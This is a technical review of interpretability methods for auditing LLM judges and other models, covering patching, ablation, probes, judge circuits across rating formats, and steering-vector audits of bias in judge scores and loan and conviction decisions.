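A planted bias in a small classifier is easy to find. Mukherjee and Sitaram applied the same tools to ordinary LLM judges and intervened on 41 of the 50 in their main panel. They first tested at what depth a judge's activations begin to determine its verdict. They ran each pair of answers in both orders, then copied the whole activation vector at the verdict position from one run into the other at one of ten depths and checked whether the verdict changed.

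In the median judge, this patch first changed most verdicts 58% of the way through the network. The logit lens, which applies the judge's own final scoring step to the vectors at earlier layers, didn't yield the final verdict until 91% of the way through. The patch took effect earlier than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, so an auditor who relied on the lens alone would place the decision too late. The depths are approximate because each judge's figure comes from only 8 to 12 pairs.

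A small set of attention heads is partly responsible for position bias. Ablating the top-ranked heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while ablating random heads reduced it by about 3%. Ablating heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so the effect wasn't specific to the texts used to find them. This is good evidence that the heads causally influence the bias. But close to half of the bias or more remained after ablation, and an auditor can cancel position bias without examining the judge's internals by running it on both orders and averaging the results.

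Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe to predict length and treated the probe's weights as a direction. Removing that direction took their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but didn't change the judge's agreement with people. If length bias were the main reason the judge got comparisons wrong, removing it should have made the judge more accurate.

The study also checked whether attribution, which needs much less compute than ablation, would find the same components. Across the 41 judges, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31. Attribution peaked at layer 30, while the effect of ablation peaked at layer 18. The reason seems to be that 82% of the biased effect was indirect, passing through later components, and more of it passed through MLP blocks than through attention. Five reward models gave a similar correlation of 0.32. An earlier estimate for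 them was about 0.97, but a check with random components showed that it was an artefact. Nadaf's comparison of two other reward models found even less agreement. Attribution is a poor basis for deciding which heads to switch off, and an auditor who uses it to draw up a shortlist is likely to miss important components.

### When the activations predict better than the verdict

Removing the length direction didn't improve the verdicts, so Mukherjee and Sitaram tried reading the judges' activations instead. Their main test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. The 50 judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels only 48.3% of the time there, compared with a median of 89% on the benchmark's easy part. Averaging over both answer orders lowered the adversarial figure to 45.6%, apparently because position bias had been hiding some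 of the length bias.

The researchers then used the human labels to train probes on the judges' activations, leaving the judges unchanged. The simpler kind of probe takes the logit lens reading at each layer as input and has 41 parameters for a 40-layer judge. It averaged 75.8%. A probe on the activation vectors themselves, compressed to 48 numbers, averaged 84.6%.

Unlike the judges, the probes learned from the benchmark's labels, so a probe could do well by learning to always pick the shorter answer, a rule that scores 79.9% on this benchmark. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram statistically removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probes. The better probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the averaged verdict scored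 48.2%.

So the activations contain something beyond the nine features that predicts which answer people prefer, but it may not be a better judgement of quality. The benchmark deliberately makes the more appealing answer the worse one, so a probe could score well by picking whichever answer the activations represent as less appealing, and the nine features don't cover everything that makes an answer look polished. The transfer results add to this doubt. Applying a probe trained on LLMBar to another benchmark, RewardBench 2, lowered accuracy by 0.29. When probes were trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth, they beat the judge's own verdict in only one case of eight, although a version that pooled the datasets gained about 0.03.

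Mukherjee and Sitaram describe four earlier studies that read ratings from activations. Maiya and colleagues (2025) showed that probes extract preferences more accurately than asking the model, across four model families and six datasets. Girrbach and colleagues (2025) derived ratings from the probabilities of the possible scores, from the probability of a "yes" and from probes, and found that probes helped where the output probabilities were poorly calibrated. Li and colleagues (2026) predicted scores from the activations of small models, mainly to avoid running a large judge. LAGER, a 2025 method, needs no training. It combines the scores that different layers would give, and its scores agreed with people's better than those from the final layer alone. By Mukherjee and Sitaram's account, none of the four offered a way to tell in advance when its method would be worth using.

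### The surface-confound score

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose a simple check to make before training a probe. They train a classifier to predict the human label from the answers' lengths alone. Its accuracy on new pairs is the surface-confound score. A score near 0.5 means that length says nothing about which answer people preferred, and a score near 1 means that length nearly settles it. These are the results for all eight benchmarks, with the simpler kind of probe:

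| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Judge's verdict | Verdict averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 |
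| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 |

The higher the score, the more the probe improved on the judge's verdict. The rank correlation was 0.90, and it stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when the researchers dropped any one benchmark. As a rule of thumb, they suggest reading the activations when the score is above about 0.75.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because it concerns ordinary probes, which read activations that still contain the surface features. Where length predicts the label, a probe can do well by picking up length, so the score may partly measure how much a probe can gain by learning about length. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predict the label 98% of the time, and after they were removed, what remained in the activations predicted the label only 0.086 better than with shuffled labels.

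The table also shows that on six of the eight benchmarks, the probe was at most about 0.05 better than averaging over both orders, which needs neither labels nor access to the judge's internals. On the other two, RewardBench 2 and LLMBar, the length classifier beat the probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram rightly reply that a length rule would make a terrible judge anywhere else, but their probes also need labels from the benchmark they will score.

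The probe, trained on 256 human labels, averaged 68.2% across six judges and four benchmarks. A prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position reached 61.7%, and a majority vote over five verdicts reached 58.1%. All of the probe's advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. The probe's confidence was also a better guide than the judges' own confidence to which LLMBar verdicts a person should check, because the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

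If the probes help by getting around misleading surface cues, they shouldn't help when a judge scores one answer at a time and has no other answer to compare it with. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on two sets of rubric scores in Indian languages and found no consistent gain from the probes. However, the judges' own scores had almost no correlation with human scores (−0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other), and each set had only 80 human scores. The judges may have had too little relevant information for a probe to find. LAGER's gains came from scoring single answers, so the format alone doesn't rule out an advantage. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that activations help whenever the error enters at the output stage, and that badly calibrated scores are another way this can happen.

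They don't claim that a judge used the information their probes found, and they avoid saying that the judge "knows" the right answer. In fact, the depth at which a patch could change a judge's verdict was unrelated to how much that judge gained from a probe. They also don't claim that the surface-confound score predicts a probe's value in every setting, that a probe works on a new benchmark without new labels, or that probes are generally better than retraining. A probe did beat a fully retrained judge, 75.3% to 65.9%, but they tried only one judge and one untuned retraining recipe, which made the judge worse than before.

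### One evaluation behind several output formats

An LLM judge's verdict on a single answer can depend on the format requested. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the example of two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The contradiction is mild, since a 3 isn't a clear yes. The researchers hypothesize that a judge first forms a single evaluation in components that all formats share, and that separate components near the end of the model then convert it into a number or a word.

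The study traced circuits in five open models on five tasks: grammar, logical inference, sentence similarity, the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and the quality of chatbot answers from RewardBench. Each task used pairs of texts with opposite correct ratings, such as a five-star and a one-star review. Both texts in a pair had the same number of tokens and were placed in the same prompt template. They were otherwise unrelated, so the circuit includes whatever distinguishes good texts from bad ones, which could be a spurious cue other than length. To trace a bias, an auditor would want pairs that differ only in the relevant cue.

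The quantity they traced is the expected rating, which weights each possible rating by the judge's probability for it:

E = Σ r × P(r)

A judge that gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5 has an expected rating of 4.4. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million connections that might matter for the grammar task, far too many to patch one by one. So Feldhus and colleagues estimated each one's importance with a gradient, much as Riggs did for SAE features:

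importance ≈ (S(clean) − S(corrupted)) · ∇R

Here S is the sending component's output for each text in a pair, and ∇R is how quickly the expected rating changes with the receiving component's input. One forward and backward sweep per pair gives an estimate for every connection, including connections between different positions in the text.

To test the estimates, the researchers began with a run on one text and restored the most important connections to their values from the other. They measured how much of the difference between the two ratings came back:

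recovery = (E(patched) − E(corrupted)) / (E(clean) − E(corrupted))

If the two texts have expected ratings of 4.4 and 1.4, and patching raises the second to 4.1, recovery is 0.9. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, patching 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in rating for the median pair. Patching random connections recovered almost none of it. The exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on Yelp and RewardBench, and Llama-3.1-8B on Yelp and inference. This is strong evidence that a small circuit is usually enough to shift a rating, though it doesn't show that the circuit is necessary.

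Feldhus and colleagues then traced a second circuit for each task, using the same texts but asking for a word such as "Yes" or "No". They call the shared part of the two circuits the Latent Evaluator, and the parts found in only one circuit the Task Formatters. For grammar on Gemma-3-12B, 3 of 17 heads were shared, 9 belonged only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the yes/no circuit. Any two overlapping lists can be divided like this, so evidence that the shared part does the evaluating has to come from experiments on that part, not from the division itself.

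### What ablating the shared circuit shows

Feldhus and colleagues first tried ablation, setting the shared components to zero. If the shared circuit is specific to judging, this should ruin the ratings but mostly spare the model's general knowledge. They tested the ablated models on exam questions and factual claims, and compared the results with those from removing equally large random sets of components. In four of the five models, removing the shared components did less damage than removing random ones on every test but one. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the shared components did more damage on the exam questions. Its score on clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 18%, while removing random components lowered it to about 56%.

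Causing less damage than a random ablation is a weak test for the smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B's clinical score fell from 78% to 48% without the shared components and to about 20% without the random ones. The questions have four options, so the random ablation left the model no better than guessing. Removing the shared components reduced its algebra score to 25%, which is also the level of guessing. The random sets matched the shared ones in size and type but could come from any layer, and some layers may be much more fragile than others. The results are clearer for the two largest models because their shared circuits contain only two or three MLP blocks, and removing those hardly affected most knowledge scores.

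Ratings collapsed when the researchers ablated the shared circuit's connections by replacing each connection's value with one from a text that deserved the opposite rating, rather than with zero. This disrupts ratings in a much more targeted way than zeroing does, so the collapse isn't directly comparable with the milder loss of knowledge.

### The transfer test and its failures

The second experiment tests the hypothesis more directly. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared components' activations while a model gave a good text a high rating. They then copied these activations into a run in which the model was about to answer "No" to a yes/no question about a bad text. If the activations contain an evaluation that doesn't depend on format, the answer should change to "Yes" (or "Entailment" on the inference task). These are the percentages of answers that changed, rounded to whole numbers,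 with an asterisk where there were 26 pairs or fewer:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100* | 92* | 25* | 15 | 0 |
| Inference | 99 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Sentence similarity | 100 | 5 | – | 50 | 97 |
| Yelp reviews | 66 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 100 | 41 | 22* | 8* | 5* |

The test succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B. In the other four models, the copied activations changed more than half of the answers in only 2 of 19 cases, and fewer than a tenth of them in 11 cases.

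Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the Task Formatters. They think the evaluation is still present, but the final components of some models can't use it when it is in another format's pattern. They suggest that the inference task is especially hard because its three possible labels compete for the signal. They also note that adding a single direction to the shared components can change ratings on tasks where copying the full pattern fails.

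These failures weaken the account. Before reporting the results, the researchers wrote that if the final components did the actual judging, the transfer "should have no effect". In most cases it had little effect, yet they still placed the evaluation in the shared components. They acknowledge that a transfer could also fail because the shared activations are themselves specific to a format. The number of labels can't fully explain the failures either. Qwen2.5-7B changed 99% of its answers on the three-label task, while three other models changed 0% to 1% on Yelp, which has only two labels, yes and no.

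Another result suggests the same thing. A direction taken from ratings on one task could raise ratings on a different task, but a direction taken from yes/no answers about similarity didn't reliably raise similarity ratings. The average similarity rating fell in two of the five models, barely changed in two and rose modestly in one. Feldhus and colleagues treat this as support for separate formatters, but it is at least as plausible that the evaluation differs between formats. Even the successes on Qwen2.5-7B may have another explanation, because copying activations from a good text may transfer the text's content as well as the model's judgment of its quality.

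The evidence therefore supports a format-independent evaluation in one of the five models. In the rest, the two formats use many of the same components, but what those components share is uncertain. A bias found in a judge's yes/no answers may therefore not appear in its ratings, and a repair in one format may not work in the other.

Feldhus and colleagues also turned their finding into a rating method by training a direction in one attention head to reproduce the model's own ratings, without human labels. On RewardBench, the direction's ratings correlated more strongly with human preferences than the judge's stated ratings did in four of the five models, but the correlation was at most 0.022 higher. The expected rating E, which is calculated from the output probabilities alone, did better than the direction in four of the five models.

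### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits inside it that computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had more than 500 consistent interpretations as simple logical steps. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

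Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks.

The judge circuits show signs of the same problem. When Feldhus and colleagues split the texts for one task in half and traced a circuit from each, the top 100 connections overlapped by about 62% for Qwen2.5-7B on inference but only 31% for Gemma-3-27B. (Overlap is the share of all the connections on either list that appear on both.) They suggest that larger models have several equivalent routes to the same rating. The choice of tracing method made even more difference. On ten pairs, their circuits overlapped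 by only 2% to 3% with those from ACDC, an older method that tests connections by removing them one at a time. That is more than chance, and the two methods agreed better about which components mattered, with an overlap of 16% to 31%. But the individual connections in a judge's circuit evidently depend a great deal on how the circuit is traced.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only needs to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Switching off the position-bias heads reduces the bias on new benchmarks, so finding them is useful even if a different set of heads would have worked as well. A claim that a judge ignores a cue is much harder to support, because even if one circuit reproduces the verdicts without the cue, the judge may have another that uses it.

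## Steering the judge to test its reliance on a cue

Steering starts from a cue, whereas patching and ablation start from parts of the judge, such as a set of attention heads, whose function the auditor wants to learn. To steer, the auditor first has to find the direction in the judge's activations that corresponds to the cue. Some researchers steer judges to correct them, for example to reduce their preference for their own writing, but an auditor does it only to measure how much the judge relies on the cue.

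### Estimating a direction for a cue

The usual method needs two sets of texts, one with the cue and one without. The auditor runs both through the judge, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the cue) − (mean activation without it)

Barez and colleagues call the result a steering vector. If activations had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) for formal answers and (1, 2) for informal ones, the direction for formality would be the difference, (2, −1). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

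The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets. If the formal answers are also longer, the direction mixes formality with length, and steering along it tests both. Counterfactual pairs reduce this problem, but the direction still includes anything else the rewriting changed. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that whether steering works often depends more on the texts than on the model, and proposes that steering works best when the two sets of activations are well separated.

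Researchers can also get a direction by taking the axis along which the differences between paired activations vary most, or by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart and using its weights. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions from six estimators on one judge using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The three estimators that summarise differences agreed closely (at least 0.93), as did the three that separate the sets (at least 0.91), but agreement between the two groups was only 0.55 to 0.65. The direction an auditor finds for a cue therefore depends partly on the estimator.

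### From steering strength to a slope

To steer, the auditor adds a multiple of the direction to the activation h at one layer:

h′ = h + λv

The later layers then run as usual on the altered activation. A positive strength λ pushes the judge towards the cue, and a negative λ pushes it away. The auditor repeats this at several strengths and fits a straight line to the outputs. The slope measures the judge's sensitivity to the direction.

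Suppose an LLM judge decides whether short essays pass, and an auditor steers it along a direction for formality. These are the average probabilities of a pass:

| Steering strength | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pass | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The probability rises by 0.06 over two units of strength, so the slope is 0.03. If the invariance requirement allows a slope of at most 0.02 in either direction, the judge fails.

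The threshold is meaningful only once the auditor has fixed the scale of v, because doubling the length of v would double the slope to 0.06 without any change in the judge. One sensible choice is to scale v so that −1 to 1 covers the range found in ordinary texts.

A judge can also depend on the cue when the slope is zero. Outputs of 0.36, 0.30 and 0.36 have a slope of zero, even though steering in either direction raises this judge's output. The average slope is also zero if steering raises the scores of half the essays and lowers the rest by the same amount. An auditor should look at the whole curve and at individual answers before passing a judge.

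### Seven cues and seven judges

Xu and colleagues began with an outside test. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects from school mathematics to medicine and social reasoning, and collected answers from six LLMs. They then made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for each of seven cues:

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
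| Source | "GPT-4:" before the answer | "GPT-2:" before the answer |
| Length | A few extra phrases | Shorter wording |
| Other reviewers | A note that most rated it highly | A note that few rated it highly |
| Citations | An invented academic reference | "Citation needed" markers |
| Tone | Scholarly wording | Emotional wording |
| Revision | A note that the answer was carefully revised | A note that no human had reviewed it |
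| Author | A note naming an LGBTQ+ advocate | A note naming a known extremist |

Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions to be strict. The unfavourable versions lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). The favourable versions raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, and these averages leave out two cues whose favourable versions lowered scores. Xu and colleagues conclude that unfavourable cues affect judges' scores more than favourable ones do.

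Llama-3.1-8B may also mark down any answer with a stray note at the end. A note that most other reviewers disliked the answer lowered its score by 1.56 points, but a note that most of them liked it also lowered the score, by 0.46 points. If the judge does penalize any note, the 1.10-point difference is a better measure of how much the reviewers' opinion matters. A neutral note would have shown the effect of the note itself.

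Xu and colleagues also asked graduate students to compare the altered answers with the originals for every cue except the source. The average ratings for overall quality were between 2.94 and 2.99, on a scale where 3 means equal quality. The researchers take this as evidence that the judges were wrong to react to the cues. This is good evidence for the changes in length and tone, but weaker evidence for the notes, because the students saw both versions and could tell that the underlying answer was the same. A judge that sees one answer, with a note that most reviewers disliked it, has some reason to lower its estimate of the answer's quality.

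### Steering the scores down and back up

The study examined the activations of three of the seven judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B). In all three, two cues shifted the activations in different directions, and the difference was clearer in later layers. The steering results come only from Llama-3.1-8B.

They estimated each direction only from pairs in which the cue had already moved the score by at least two points the expected way. They argue that if a cue doesn't change the score, there is no failure to explain. This is reasonable for studying how a bias works when it occurs, but it means that the two activations in each pair differ both because one text contains the cue and because the judge is about to give that text a lower score. Near the end of the network, a direction for "reviewers disliked this" could therefore be largely a direction for "low score".

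Xu and colleagues then steered the judge by adding the direction to clean answers to imitate the bias, and subtracting it from answers with the cue to undo the bias. In each case they looked for the strength that had the largest effect while keeping at least 93% of the outputs valid scores and roughly preserving the answers' original ranking. This was nearly always the highest strength those limits allowed.

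The next table gives the results of adding a direction to clean answers for four unfavourable cues. The figures are distances, in points, between the score distributions before and after each change.

| Cue | Cue written into the text | Steering with its own direction | Steering with another cue's direction | Steering in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
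| Author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The right direction had 6 to 11 times the effect of random directions of the same size, so steering doesn't work merely by disturbing the judge. The fourth column shows an even more useful control, the direction for a different cue. It had less than half the effect of the right direction, which suggests that each direction contains something specific to its cue. But it still had at least about three to four times the effect of a random direction, so the directions also have something in common. This may be a general tendency to lower the score, which the selection of pairs would produce.

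Steering with the wrong cue's direction moved the scores 72% to 91% as far as writing the real cue into the text did (compare the fourth column with the second). Without this control, an auditor could find that steering with a cue's direction reproduces most of the cue's effect and conclude that the judge had used that direction, even though another cue's direction would have moved the scores nearly as far.

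Subtracting the direction removed 52% to 62% of the gap between the biased and original scores for the three cues tested. When the researchers estimated the directions on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest, subtraction still removed 45% to 54%. The score had also fallen by at least two points in every held-out pair, so this test doesn't show what subtraction does to an answer whose cue had no effect.

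Xu and colleagues report that moving the activations along the direction is sufficient to change the judge's scores. They don't claim that the judge's ordinary bias works through that direction. Their result is good evidence of causal influence but only suggestive evidence of causal use.

### Predicting which verdicts will be degraded

A developer might also use the same directions to identify which verdicts to distrust. For each answer, Xu and colleagues measured how far Llama-3.1-8B's activations lay along the bias directions at every layer. They trained a simple classifier on these measurements to predict whether a cue would lower the score by at least one point. On three benchmarks held out of training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o-mini, which read the answer but had no access to the activations, reached about 0.63. Holding out other combinations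 of benchmarks gave the classifier AUCs between 0.80 and 0.83.

The comparison gives the activations an advantage, because the classifier was trained on this judge's own verdicts and GPT-4o-mini had no training for the task. The notes also came from fixed templates, and some cues had far more effect than others. The unfavourable note about reviewers lowered the score by 1.56 points on average, while emotional wording lowered it by 0.07. A text classifier trained on the same verdicts could have learned to recognise the notes and might have done much better than 0.63. The test used new benchmarks but the same seven cues, so the result doesn't show that the directions would flag an unlisted cue.

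It's also unclear how much the bias directions contributed. Across all nine benchmarks, a classifier that used them had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for one that used only a general summary of the activations. A more elaborate model did better than either on familiar benchmarks (0.90) but fell to 0.75 on the new ones. When the suspected cue is a note that can be removed, an auditor can delete it and run the judge again to measure the actual change in score.

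### A steering audit of decisions about people

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, developed steering into a full audit procedure. They audited decisions about people, such as whether an applicant is a good credit risk, and not the grading of AI output. Their study is therefore evidence about the method, and it can't tell us how biased AI judges are. The procedure has six steps, which they illustrate with a bank that uses an LLM to assess loan applicants:

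1. Describe the setting, including who uses the model and what it decides.
2. State the requirements. Here, gender must not affect the rating.
3. Write the test cases. The researchers turned 1,000 applicant records into text and gave the gender as "unknown".
4. Estimate a direction for gender from a separate collection of texts.
5. Steer the model along this direction for every applicant, at several strengths, and record the ratings.
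6. Calculate the average slope and compare it with the threshold.

Cyberey and colleagues changed the basic technique in three ways. In place of a plain difference of averages, they weighted each text by how strongly the model itself associated it with one gender or the other. They also removed whatever gender signal an applicant's text already carried before adding their own:

h′ = h − ρu + λv

Here u is the direction v rescaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h lies along u from the average for neutral texts. Two applicants with different starting points along u therefore move to the same neutral point and then shift by λ. The researchers used held-out texts to scale v so that strengths from −1 to 1 match the range of gender signals the model shows. This deals with the problem of arbitrary units that arose in the invented example.

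The procedure was applied to four simulated tasks and compared with an outside test that changed the text. For university admissions and medical questions, both methods usually found little bias, so steering doesn't find bias everywhere. The methods disagreed widely on the other two tasks. When Llama-3.1-8B rated credit risks, stating the applicant's gender changed the predicted rate of bad credit by less than 1 percentage point, but steering gave a slope of about 5 points, against men. When the legal model Saul-7B decided whether to convict a defendant from a sample of their speech, the outside test found a racial gap of about 2.5 points (2.91 in the detailed results), but steering gave a slope of about 20, against Black defendants.

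These pairs of numbers are in different units. The outside test measures the gap between two groups of texts, while the slope is the change per unit of steering. If the texts for men and women differ by only 0.14 units along the gender direction, a slope of 5 produces a gap of 0.7 points, so both results can be right. In that case, the outside test measures the bias for these texts, and the slope indicates how much worse it could be for texts with a stronger gender signal.

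### What supports the steering results

Cyberey and colleagues tested this last possibility with names. They removed the statement of gender from the credit applications and inserted first names, using US records of how often parents give each name to girls and boys. With names given to only one sex, Llama-3.1-8B's gap rose to 4.26 points, close to the steering slope and in the same direction. The result was clearer for a finance model. Stating the gender suggested a bias of 1.10 points against women, but steering gave a slope of 3.66 against men, and using names also indicated a bias against men.

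This is the best evidence in the study that steering can reveal a bias that a standard outside test misses. The rise was abrupt, however. When the test included names that were at least 90% male or female, Llama-3.1-8B's gap was only 1.26 points. Names used for only one sex may also be rarer or associated with particular ethnic groups, which could explain some of the larger gap. The name test is itself an outside test, so a careful auditor could have found the bias without steering, but steering gave a reason to keep looking after the first test had found almost nothing.

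The researchers also checked whether steering had disturbed other information about the applicants. They used the Sobol' index, which measures the share of the variation in a model's output that one input variable explains. Steering changed the indices of the five most important variables, such as credit history, by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.02 for stating the gender and up to 0.07 for adding names. So steering seems to have left the model's use of the listed variables intact. But the index can't detect changes in anything that isn't a variable in the profiles, such as how educated the writer sounds.

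A third check used directions estimated from a second collection of texts, in which people wrote as themselves and as members of another racial group. The slope for Llama-3.1-8B's credit ratings changed only slightly, from −5.11 to −4.82.

### When an outside test points the other way

The finding about Saul-7B is the most striking and the least secure. In the original outside test, race was implicit. The defendant spoke either African American Language, a dialect common among Black Americans, or White Mainstream English. Cyberey and colleagues also ran a version that stated the speaker's race. These are the results for convictions, where a positive number means a bias against Black defendants:

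| Model | Outside test, dialect | Outside test, stated race | Steering, first direction | Steering, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

When the text stated race, all four models convicted Black speakers less often, with a difference of 14.70 points for Saul-7B. Steering produced an effect in the opposite direction for all four. The dialect test agreed with steering only for Saul-7B.

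Cyberey and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two outside tests to the dialect texts, because the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one on its label. Developers may also have trained the models to avoid open discrimination, so that they are lenient when a person's race is named but not when the text is in dialect. If so, steering may have exposed a prejudice that the stated-race test misses. But the steering direction might instead represent informal or non-standard writing, since the first collection paired African American Language from Twitter and elsewhere with more standard versions. Either way, the slope has the wrong sign for a court that states the defendant's race, so it can't serve as a general measure of the model's racial bias.

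With the second direction, Saul-7B's slope falls from 19.66 to 4.62. Cyberey and colleagues point out that the two directions came from different layers and had different scales, which probably explains much of the drop. But an auditor would face the same choices, and with a threshold of 5 points, the model would fail with one direction and pass with the other. The slope is positive with both directions, and its size is fairly similar between them for the other three models. These results support the claim that pushing the models along these directions leads to more convictions, but they don't support a figure of 20 points.

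For gender and credit, the two directions agree with each other and with an outside test. For race and convictions, the directions agree with each other but mostly not with the outside tests. The name test did not cover the convictions task, so the large result there lacks the check that made the smaller credit result persuasive.

### Steering into states that no text produces

One objection to both studies is that steering puts the model into a state that no text would produce, so the verdict may change for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes how weak steering may leave the output unchanged, while strong steering can produce activations that the later layers never received in training.

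Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It sorts inputs into classes A and B using three internal units, and a total above zero means A. There are two natural inputs of each class. The researchers calculated the average difference between the classes and added it to the B inputs:

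| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| First B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second B, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering made the network classify both B inputs as A. In the first case it worked entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. In the second it worked through unit 1, which also identifies a natural A. An auditor who saw only the totals would count both as successes and might conclude that unit 3 helps the network recognise A. When Grant and colleagues moved the steered activations to the nearest mixture of natural A inputs, the total no longer rose above zero.

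They also found that three common methods, including steering by average differences and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, move the activations of real language models away from their natural distribution. The unnatural part may have no effect on later layers, so experiments that use these methods aren't necessarily wrong. But it can also cause side effects that appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the tiny network, the same edit gave the intended answer in one context and a third, unrelated answer in another.

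Effective steering can move a model's activations much further than a natural change of prompt does. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave language models prompts with scrambled worked examples, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish translations, and used steering to restore the right behaviour. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the difference in activations between a scrambled and a correct prompt in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long in a Llama model. They produced 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of a reference method that copied in the correct prompt's activations at all the remaining layers. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to the length of the natural difference, these figures fell to 0.7% and 1.7%.

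Shih and colleagues also tried other directions at the full length. In the Llama model, none had much useful effect, so the effect was specific to the intended direction even though the steering was unnaturally strong. In the Qwen model, three of the other directions worked at least as well as the intended one, while a random direction was much weaker. Two of the three came from the natural difference between correct and scrambled prompts, but the third was a steering vector for a different task. An audit whose only control is a random direction could therefore wrongly suggest that an effect is specific to the intended direction. The study covered one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, and neither task involved judging.

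The objection applies more strongly to *Inside the Unfair Judge*. Its steering strengths were close to the maximum the judge could tolerate, and steering moved the scores about twice as far as the cues did. The paper reports that biased and clean activations have nearly the same overall length at almost every layer, but it doesn't compare the steering strengths with the shift that a real cue causes along the same direction. The objection applies less to Cyberey and colleagues, who scaled their steering to the model's own range. However, they calculated that range from a different kind of text and steered at every position, whereas perhaps only a few words in an ordinary loan application carry a gender signal.

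### Telling reliance from disruption

Some edits do change information that a model later uses. Shih and colleagues trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a binary value that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this value in the activations without changing the written text, then checked the next state the model wrote. In the first model they tested, the next state matched the altered value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the upcoming move, the next state changed to match, so the edit had given the model a new value to compute with, not just a new answer.

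An auditor could adapt this test to a judge by changing how the cue should affect the score. Suppose steering towards "longer" raises the score. The auditor can rewrite the instructions to favour short answers, confirm that actually padding an answer now lowers its score, and steer again. If the direction represents length, steering should now lower the score too. If the score still rises, the direction probably acts on the score itself. This would be a good way to find out what the directions in *Inside the Unfair Judge* have in common.

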